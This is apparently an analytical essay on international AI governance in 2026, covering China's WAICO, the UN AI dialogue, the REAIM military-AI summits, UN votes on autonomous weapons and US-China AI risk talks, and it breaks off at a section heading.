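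Guo accepted the danger without saying whether China would slow down. He probably had good reason to avoid the question. If every country slowed equally, the United States would keep its lead. A Chinese official might also wonder why the leading companies had chosen this moment to ask for a slowdown, while Washington was still restricting the chips China needs to catch up. Someone who takes the danger seriously could reply that these objections don't make the technology safer.

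Sending the matter to the UN takes time. If capabilities really are doubling every few months, a forum that meets once a year and works by consensus will always be discussing models that developers have already replaced. China seems to recognise this in practice. On 23 October 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). The proposal is sensible, since those two countries have most of the computing power. But it is in tension with Mao's principle that AI does not belong to major countries, because the other 191 UN members would live under rules that China and the United States had discussed first.

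### How WAICO works

On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as founding members alongside China. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders. Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan also signed, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities.

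Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By November the total had reached 38. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined. China invited the European Commission to join in October, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur.

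China describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to RCC, its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* adds that WAICO will help members share experience, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI into industry and medicine. WAICO is to treat the UN as the central platform for global governance.

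None of these functions would allow WAICO to inspect a member's laboratories or penalise a member that broke a rule. The foreign ministry's account of the signing contains nothing on a budget, membership fees or voting rules. If China pays for most of the organisation's work, it will have most of the influence over which projects go ahead, whatever the voting rules are. If members pay equal shares, poor countries will be paying for a service they expected to receive free.

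WAICO was still being set up in the autumn. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, according to remarks by Guo quoted in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, and it will run the organisation for the time being. Russia accepted the agreement in November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. As the depositary, China keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

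At the organisation's first meeting, in Beijing, Iran proposed a special department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said that some members had received the idea well (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). The Iranian delegation also asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, criticised "unilateral coercive measures", and condemned what it called American and Israeli use of AI in war against Iran. Iran is under heavy American sanctions, which gives it its own reasons to want an organisation that does not include the United States.

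Western experts have been dismissive of WAICO. At a July 2026 forum that Tanner and colleagues describe, participants called it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments and said that few of its signatories were African. The first criticism is fair, but the second looks overstated, because thirteen African countries, about a third of the membership, had signed by the end of that month. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in the Business Times, is more persuasive in arguing that WAICO deserves attention because it can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. If officials in thirty ministries train on Chinese models and write their procurement rules around Chinese standards, they would buy Chinese products without being ordered to.

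### The UN's dialogue and its scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI to carry out a commitment in its Global Digital Compact of 2024. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion among all member states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the evidence for those discussions. The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

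The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. It was the first international forum on AI to give all 193 UN member states a place, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. Delegates discussed AI's opportunities, the AI gap between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States, which rejects UN governance of AI, sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

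The panel presented its first report at the meeting. The report argues that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the findings. This probably makes it easier for rival governments to accept the panel's facts. It also leaves the 193 governments to decide what to do about those facts, and they are far less likely to agree on that.

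The meeting's main product was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect the many existing AI initiatives, help them use compatible terms and methods, and let smaller groups of countries move ahead on subjects they care about. A partnerships hub would support this work. Chatham House says the UN cannot bind the United States or China through the Dialogue or compete with either country's own grouping. But it can help other countries keep their rules compatible, so that a developer in Ghana, for example, does not have to satisfy three regulators in three different ways.

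The Dialogue's future is uncertain. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year mandate. Because the Dialogue rests on a General Assembly resolution, a new secretary-general could not abolish it alone, but could neglect it. Chatham House suggests holding it alongside the UN telecommunications agency's annual AI summit, partly to save resources. The Dialogue also has less leverage than even a modest national programme. In July the US State Department announced that it expected to award three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths.

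### What middle powers and developing countries want

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, by which they meant the skills and infrastructure that let a country develop and use AI itself. Most other groups put safety first.

A researcher in California worries about what the next model might do, while a minister whose hospitals have no AI models has a more immediate problem. Both concerns are reasonable, and capacity and safety overlap more than ranking one above the other suggests. A government without trained staff can't test an imported model or tell whether it works in the local language. But if developing countries come to see "safety" as a reason to deny them technology, they will resist safety measures, and China's opposition to "exclusive groups" appeals to that suspicion.

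Many of these governments take help from both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at its summit in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in the future of global AI. Singapore signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November and has been open to building its own models on Chinese ones. Costa Rica, which made the proposal in Geneva for compatible rules, is also a member of Pax Silica.

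Tanzania's position between China and the United States depends on the issue. Chinese companies built its national fibre network with loans from the Chinese state, and Tanzania's ambassador in Beijing signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July. But Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's information technology commission, told Capelouto that in AI "America leads the pack" and China was "just catching up". He is developing a national model that local start-ups can build on with either country's technology. Cameroon is testing a small model for its civil servants. It trained the model on government data and runs it on a mainframe from the American company IBM.

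European governments are more firmly on the American side but share some of the worry about access. The European Commission signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU. Tanner and colleagues report that many of the initiative's members wanted reassurance about their access to American models after the June suspension. Some companies have begun to use Chinese models where American ones are too expensive or hard to get, and others mix the two.

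Refusing to choose between the United States and China gives these countries some bargaining power, because each superpower has a reason to make a better offer. But this works only while American and Chinese products remain compatible and neither superpower punishes customers for dealing with the other. If their standards split, a country with limited money would struggle to maintain two sets of systems. Work on shared terms and risk categories therefore matters more to Costa Rica than to the United States or China.

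### Cooperation as a way to compete

The main objection to China's case is that the country's appeals for cooperation are a competitive strategy. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that China's approach "follows a familiar pattern", in which promises of partnership give way to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard Chinese technical standards". On this view, China wants influence in countries that the United States has neglected, markets for its companies, and an international majority that condemns American export controls.

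Almost every principle that China proposes would help China in particular. Open trade in AI components would end its shortage of chips, and opposition to "exclusive groups" would weaken the alliances that enforce the shortage. In Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is what he thinks Washington does when it restricts exports. China has also used low prices to dominate markets before. It sold cheap solar panels and electric vehicles around the world, and their designs became standards in practice. A company that gives away its models can hope for something similar, as the White House does when it promotes American open-weight models.

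China is also building a very large AI industry at home. The Xinhua article that announced WAICO as an achievement of all mankind called China "a global leader in AI development". It reported that China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and that the country had more than 6,200 AI companies. Chinese AI companies talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence much as American ones do. It is hard to believe that a government directing all this doesn't care who comes out ahead.

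China's embassy in Washington responds that AI is "not the exclusive domain of any single major country" and that Beijing opposes ideological lines and technological barriers. Wang Jian, who designed the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba and now runs a government-backed institute, argues from the customer's point of view: "Having a choice for the rest of the world is very important." Their defence is stronger than critics allow on one point. China's large domestic AI programme is consistent with the Initiative, which asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and contains no promise that China would stop building it or trying to build it well.

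Open weights also count in China's favour because they free users from dependence on the supplier, as American open-weight models do. Buyers of Chinese-built roads and telephone networks never had that freedom. The Chinese models do raise problems of trust, because many of their developers have not disclosed the training data and some models repeat Beijing's positions on sensitive subjects. An agency that used one to study the chip industry might receive a slanted account of Taiwan. But the China analyst Samm Sacks argues that these models do not censor uniformly, and that users abroad can alter the restrictions because the weights are public. Users need the skills to find the slant before they can remove it, which is another reason training matters as much as access.

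Some sceptics, including the technology analyst Kyle Chan, make the opposite complaint, that China's AI diplomacy lacks substance. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' forum observed that published models had done more for other countries' capacity than diplomatic promises had. If they are right, WAICO is not yet of much use for either dominating other countries or helping them.

An offer made out of self-interest can still benefit those who accept it. The United States rebuilt Western Europe's economies after 1945 partly to keep Soviet influence out, and the Europeans were still better off. A government in Dar es Salaam needs to know whether the offer will last once it no longer suits the country making it. China has so far given away what it loses little by sharing, and it has little advanced computing power, the scarcest input, to give. Its companies publish models while they trail the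 American leaders and need to attract users. Tanner and colleagues' participants already saw commercial pressure pushing some Chinese developers towards staged releases, in which the public gets a model later or only in part. If Chinese models catch up and their makers keep publishing them in full, it will be much harder to suspect that they share them only while it suits them.

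## The case for agreeing on responsible application

Governments that want agreements on responsible application assume that no major power will give up military AI, so they try to agree on how armed forces use it. Since 2023 they have worked through a US-launched declaration, three international summits and a series of UN resolutions. The United States and China both took part at first, but by 2026 neither would endorse the summits' conclusions. More than 160 countries still vote for UN resolutions on the subject.

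### Why rules on use seem within reach

Rules on the military use of AI appeal to states partly because they leave capabilities alone, and partly because many of them describe what a competent army would do anyway. An army that deploys a targeting system without testing it may hit its own soldiers. If nobody knows which officer can order a drone to attack, commanders have lost control of part of their force. A government therefore gains by testing its systems, training their operators and keeping a clear chain of command, even if its enemy does none of this.

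Rivals can see very little of each other's military software, so it helps if each has its own reasons to keep an agreement. Each also has reason to want the other to keep it, because a badly tested system across the border could start a fight that neither government wanted.

Other rules create a greater military disadvantage. Suppose a government promises that an officer will approve every target. The delay matters little when a drone has been watching one building for three hours, but it is very dangerous when forty missiles are approaching a ship. A state that keeps the promise might lose to one that doesn't. How much an agreement on responsible use restrains states depends largely on whether it contains rules that slow their armed forces in battle.

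### "Responsible use" and its relatives

In 2021 a motion in the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons. According to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the first REAIM summit on military AI, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, grew out of that motion. The summit produced a "Call to Action" but no treaty. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023) describes the summit's subject as the "responsible development, deployment and use" of military AI.

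On the second day of the summit, the US State Department published its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the final text with a legal commentary. That text contains the same three nouns in the same order. Because the two texts appeared at the same conference, neither government is clearly the source of the phrase.

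Both texts cover development as well as application, but they concern how carefully a state builds its systems and set no limit on how many it builds or how powerful they are.

The wording varies in later documents. In *With AI, best choice is cooperation*, Sun and Zhao (2023) of Tsinghua University in Beijing called the agreement on "responsible use" a first step between China and the United States, and wanted common standards for the "safe application of AI". The UN General Assembly prefers the more neutral "application of artificial intelligence in the military domain". At the third REAIM summit, in 2026, the endorsing states added "responsible by design", meaning that care should begin when engineers plan a system. Officials write "responsible use" more often than "responsible application", but the idea is the same.

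The word "responsible" has two meanings in these texts. It can mean careful, as when an army tests a system before using it, or answerable, as in the Call to Action's demand, quoted by Courthouse News, "to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". A government can be one without being the other, so governments that want different things can agree on the same word.

### The American declaration

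The State Department described its declaration as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines" on best practice, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. The declaration contains ten measures and is based on the principle that armed forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

American officials changed the declaration's text during 2023. The February version, in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), required AI in armed conflict to accord with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners in war. The final version, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps that rule and also requires all military use of AI to comply with international law. It therefore applies more clearly to an army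 that uses AI to patrol a border in peacetime. The final version also refers to autonomous "functions and systems", not just "systems", so it covers a crewed aircraft that performs one task autonomously.

Support for the declaration grew quickly. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) recorded 45 states joining the United States to begin implementing it, and the Pentagon's news service soon gave a total of 47 (Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*).

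Endorsing states hold expert meetings, share practices and help each other build skills, according to UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. None of these activities involves one state checking another. The endorsers also acknowledge that concepts of AI and autonomy "are subject to a range of interpretations", so two states could disagree about whether the declaration covers a given missile.

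The programme seems to have lost momentum under Trump. In February 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, referred to the skills work "previously done" under the declaration and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it (*Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*).

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, told the closing session in The Hague that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The official Dutch list covers "countries and territories", which may account for part of the difference.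 About 20 other countries attended without signing that day.

The United States and China both endorsed the first document while Washington was tightening its chip controls, which suggests that neither saw the text as an obstacle to competing. China also recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

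South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. Around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed its "Blueprint for Action".

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of several months. Of the 85 states attending, 35 endorsed its document, "Pathways to Action", at the summit, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Three weeks later, Harjani and Liu (2026) counted 40 in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*. By July, the official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) included 45 states, but not the United States or China.

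| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 to more than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

The nuclear-armed states on the Spanish list are Britain, France and Pakistan. Ukraine is also on it, which shows that a country at war can find the text acceptable.

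### What "Pathways to Action" commits its endorsers to

The endorsers of REAIM's *Pathways to Action* "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", including companies and universities as well as states, to take about twenty steps, but they do not quite promise anything. The verbs also vary widely in strength. Armies are to "ensure" that operators and commanders receive training, including time to get used to a system before using it in operations, but they need only "consider" assessing the risks before deploying it. They are also to "encourage" clear chains of command, although they draw up their own and could simply make them clear.

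Under paragraph 12, AI that helps officers make decisions "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the proper degree of human involvement depends on the context, the system, and the training and fatigue of the people involved. The mention of fatigue is useful because an officer who has spent fourteen hours approving a suggested target every twenty seconds is still formally exercising judgement. The drafters evidently had something like this in mind, but they set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may make.

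The paragraph also covers only systems that advise people, so it excludes drones that pick and strike their own targets. The endorsers leave such weapons to separate UN talks, which they merely note.

Paragraph 15, on testing, is more demanding. Armies should link each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". An army that has tested a system for finding tanks in a desert should test it again before using it to find trucks in a city. The paragraph does not specify who should do the testing or what counts as passing. The requirements should also be "proportionate to intended benefits and risks", and a government that is losing a war could judge the benefits to be very large.

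Paragraph 23 asks states to build trust by sharing information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review for military AI, "where consistent with national security". Each state decides what its national security allows, and nobody else has a right to see its reasons. A government could therefore refuse every request and still claim to be following the document.

Even a government that shared everything on the list would reveal how it reviews weapons but not what the reviews found. A rival worried about a particular missile would most want to know how often it hits the wrong target. A similar caveat applies to visits to military facilities.

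Without such a phrase, probably no state with a serious weapons programme would have signed, since armies do not reveal secrets in return for a voluntary declaration. Even with it, the United States and China did not sign.

An international commission attached to REAIM made five main recommendations in September 2025, but Harjani and Liu find that only two reached the final text. The drafters left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

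### Why fewer states signed

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries faced no limits. He said that "Russia and China are moving very fast", so it was urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use, two goals that "go hand-in-hand".

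If the whole subject were a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary declaration would be useless. Brekelmans did not draw that conclusion, perhaps because, as his last remark suggests, testing and training are worth doing even if Russia does neither. The dilemma does apply to rules that slow an army down, but "Pathways to Action" contains few of those. His explanation therefore fits the fear of where such agreements might lead better than it fits this agreement.

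Others blame tension between the United States and its European allies, which several delegates told Reuters had made some countries hesitant to sign anything. Harjani and Liu mention European fears that the United States might annex Greenland, along with disputes over Ukraine and over regulating large technology companies. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington or Beijing find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose.

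The list of endorsers gives this some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the five EU members missing from it. All five belong to NATO and border Russia or Ukraine, so they have reason to avoid both annoying the United States and limiting their own options against Russia. But Finland and Romania have similar reasons for caution, and they signed.

Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, gave a different reason. Some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. If she is right, the summits lost support partly because they were making progress. A specific paragraph on testing is harder to endorse than the principle that AI should be responsible, because opposition politicians can quote it against the government.

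Another theory is that states moved to the UN, where a parallel discussion of military AI began in 2024. Harjani and Liu call this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to bring the summits' ideas to a wider audience. Whatever the sponsors intended, other governments may still have felt that a UN vote was enough.

The American refusal is the easiest to explain, because Washington had already rejected international governance of AI and had just voted against a UN resolution on military AI. But its stated objection was to centralised control, and "Pathways to Action" creates no body that could exercise it.

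### How the General Assembly has voted

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024, and the United States voted for it. In November 2025 the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, considered a similar text. It urged states to address the "opportunities and challenges" of applying AI in the military domain and authorised a three-day meeting in 2026. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against this text. The US delegation said it risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

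A three-day meeting to exchange views is far from centralised control. The delegation was presumably objecting to what might follow, since it said the resolution "risks starting down" that path. Some governments may have stayed away from "Pathways to Action" for the same reason.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in opposing it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025)). China neither opposed it nor abstained. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third version with 171 votes in favour, up from 166 there a year earlier. The new version adds a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026)).

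Support for the general idea of responsible application has grown slightly at the UN but fallen at the summits. A government risks very little by voting for a UN resolution, since most others are voting the same way and the text mainly sets up meetings. Endorsing a summit document requires ministers to approve a list of practices for their own army.

In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted a more specific resolution, on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems. Harjani and Liu point out that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, which leaves China among the abstainers, although Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

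Part of the explanation may be that the resolution made its demand "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed governments treat warily. They may also accept a limit more readily when they state it themselves than when it comes from countries without nuclear weapons.

### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. These talks are a hard test of the view that agreements on use are easier than agreements on capability, because the rules would affect how armies fight.

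The year began to look promising on 5 September, when a Dutch-chaired group of experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). All 128 states accepted it, including the United States and Russia, though Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused those two and their allies of trying to weaken it. In October the General Assembly voted 163 to 5 for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

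The First Committee first voted on the subject three years earlier, approving a resolution by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The United States neither opposed the text nor abstained. India voted no in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026, and China abstained both times. A French expert, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, described China's position to the news agency AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

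The Convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide whether to open negotiations. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the EU and civil society groups, which kept the conference from adopting an agenda on the first day (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

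At UN talks on AI killer robots that ended on 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Around 100 countries had backed regulation. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the two-year mandate a "concrete result" (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)).

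Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed the outcome but recalled that Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding agreement by the end of 2026 (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

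Other states share the blame with Russia and the United States. The Russian news site The Insider, citing The Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye wanted a political document without the force of a treaty. All six had endorsed "Pathways to Action".

### Does "responsible" mean anything?

Human rights experts and academics criticised the 2023 Call to Action because it was not legally binding and did not address weapons such as AI-guided drones. The broader complaint is that "responsible" is so vague that any government could endorse it. It is hard, for example, to find a weapon that endorsing "Pathways to Action" would stop a government from building or using. Much of the document restates duties under existing law, which Russia also says it accepts.

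The complaint is weaker for training and testing. An army that gave an untested system to untrained soldiers would plainly be breaking the terms. The drop in signatures also weakens the complaint, since at least 40 of the 85 states in A Coruña had not endorsed the document by July. Some may have held back for political reasons, but Afina's account suggests that others objected to something in the text.

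A second objection is that the language makes military AI respectable. "Pathways to Action" opens by saying that such AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". A defence minister who wants money for autonomous drones can show parliament a document that 45 governments support. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary call for a treaty on autonomous weapons led to a summit at which governments discussed how to use AI well.

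Horowitz and Kahn answer that armies are adopting AI whether or not diplomats approve. They cite new AI tools in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and argue that UN negotiators risk losing touch with what happens on the battlefield. They think armies want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, so a forum where they can do that is useful even if it produces no prohibitions.

The objection would be stronger if states used the summits as a substitute for binding law, but the evidence that they do is mixed. The six countries that preferred a political document in Geneva had all endorsed "Pathways to Action", but so had Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of the seven that proposed negotiations. Governments can evidently treat responsible use either as a step towards a treaty or as making one unnecessary.

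The third complaint, that agreements on use do not restrain the race in capability, is true. Supporters of these agreements never claimed otherwise, and Brekelmans wanted both faster development and responsible use. But the race can undermine the rules on use, because testing a system for each of its uses takes time. "Pathways to Action" itself warns of "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods", including AI beyond human ability. An army that receives a new model every few months and believes its rival does too will be tempted to test less.

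Sun and Zhao hoped in 2023 that agreement on military use would lead the United States and China to cooperate on standards and research. They also warned that the narrative of great-power competition could crowd out such hopes. Three years later, the two governments had stopped endorsing even the texts on military use.

### Shared terms before rules

Defenders of responsible-use agreements argue that governments need a common vocabulary before they can write binding rules. No one can ban a weapon without defining it, and two armies cannot compare their testing if they mean different things by "tested". They see the declarations as preparation for binding rules and think it unfair to judge them as treaties.

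The definition of an autonomous weapon that states accepted in September 2026 is the best evidence for this reply. Governments that opposed binding rules still agreed on what the rules would be about, and campaigners no longer have to answer the argument that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is. Thöni thinks states can settle in the next two years which of these weapons humanitarian law forbids and which need regulation.

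States took more than a decade to agree on the definition, and within eleven weeks of doing so they had declined to commit themselves to binding rules. The timing is evidence that a shared definition is not enough. Agreement on terms removed one obstacle, but the main one was that some powerful armies want the weapons. States can also bargain over the definition itself, because a state that helps write it has a strong incentive to exclude its own systems.

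Some preparatory work goes on without the great powers having to sign anything. In the summer of 2026, UNIDIR opened a centre on AI and security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It planned to start an international forum on military AI in October and was drafting voluntary guidelines for companies (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, but the five governments that disagree most about nuclear command and autonomous weapons are paying for a place to discuss both.

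## The case for competing while cooperating on shared dangers

The United States and China both declined to endorse the REAIM document in February 2026, but by the end of September they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. Supporters of this approach think rivals should keep competing for the lead and cooperate only where an accident, a misread signal or a third party could hurt them both. They do not ask either country to slow down or share its technology.

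Supporters of this approach argue that two countries can want incompatible things and still share some interests. The United States and China cannot both lead in AI, but neither wants criminals to use the other's models to attack its banks, and neither wants to retaliate for an accident it mistook for an attack. Bad relations increase the risk of that mistake, because a government that expects an attack is more likely to interpret an accident as one. Supporters therefore don't think the two countries have to become friendlier before they talk.

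### How each side describes it

In a speech on 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads for the United States on relations with China, said the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reports. He expected them to share practices on human control, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and set up a direct channel for alerts, none of which limits what either country may build.

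Ten days later a CNBC interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could agree limits on military AI with China while trying to win the AI race. He replied that these were "two very different" matters (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He said "We must stay ahead" in the race because Chinese models were "dangerous" and strong American laboratories were the best defence against them. He said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

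Chinese officials do not usually describe the relationship as a competition that needs limits. In May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States "should work together to promote the development and governance of ...", according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. His call to work together on development goes further than anything Bessent has offered.

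Chinese scholars come closer to his position. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai describes a security dilemma, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. She argues that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bessent raised the same danger in May, saying he wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

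The two governments can agree on that danger more easily than they can act on it, because criminals can use the open-weight models that many Chinese companies publish. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises both governments to keep open-source policy, export controls and access to American models out of the talks. That would avoid a quarrel, but the two sides would then discuss how to defend against misuse without discussing how criminals obtain the models.

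### From San Francisco to Beijing

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides did not meet again under Biden. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva meeting stalled, and therefore argue that each delegation should combine senior officials with technical experts. At the time, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, saw some common ground, since both countries had supported earlier international texts on military AI.

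The one specific agreement of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since no government is known to want a machine to make that decision, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance. The Straits Times reports that little cooperation followed until 2026.

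By then AI had become a more immediate security problem. Anthropic had withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* reported that Washington was waiting for China to name a counterpart to Bessent before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

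Bessent and Guo announced the same talks with different ideas of who would set the terms. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent did not think the discussions would be happening if China were ahead. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the result "and then roll those out to the world". Guo spoke of two major powers serving the "common well-being of the international community".

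*Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that the participants also changed between Biden's meetings with Xi and Trump's. Foreign ministry and State Department officials dominated Biden's meetings, while Trump's summits involved more trade officials and the heads of technology companies. SIPRI thinks this helped the two sides agree on concrete mechanisms. Their presence also made AI one item in a trade negotiation.

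### The Washington summit and the name of the technology

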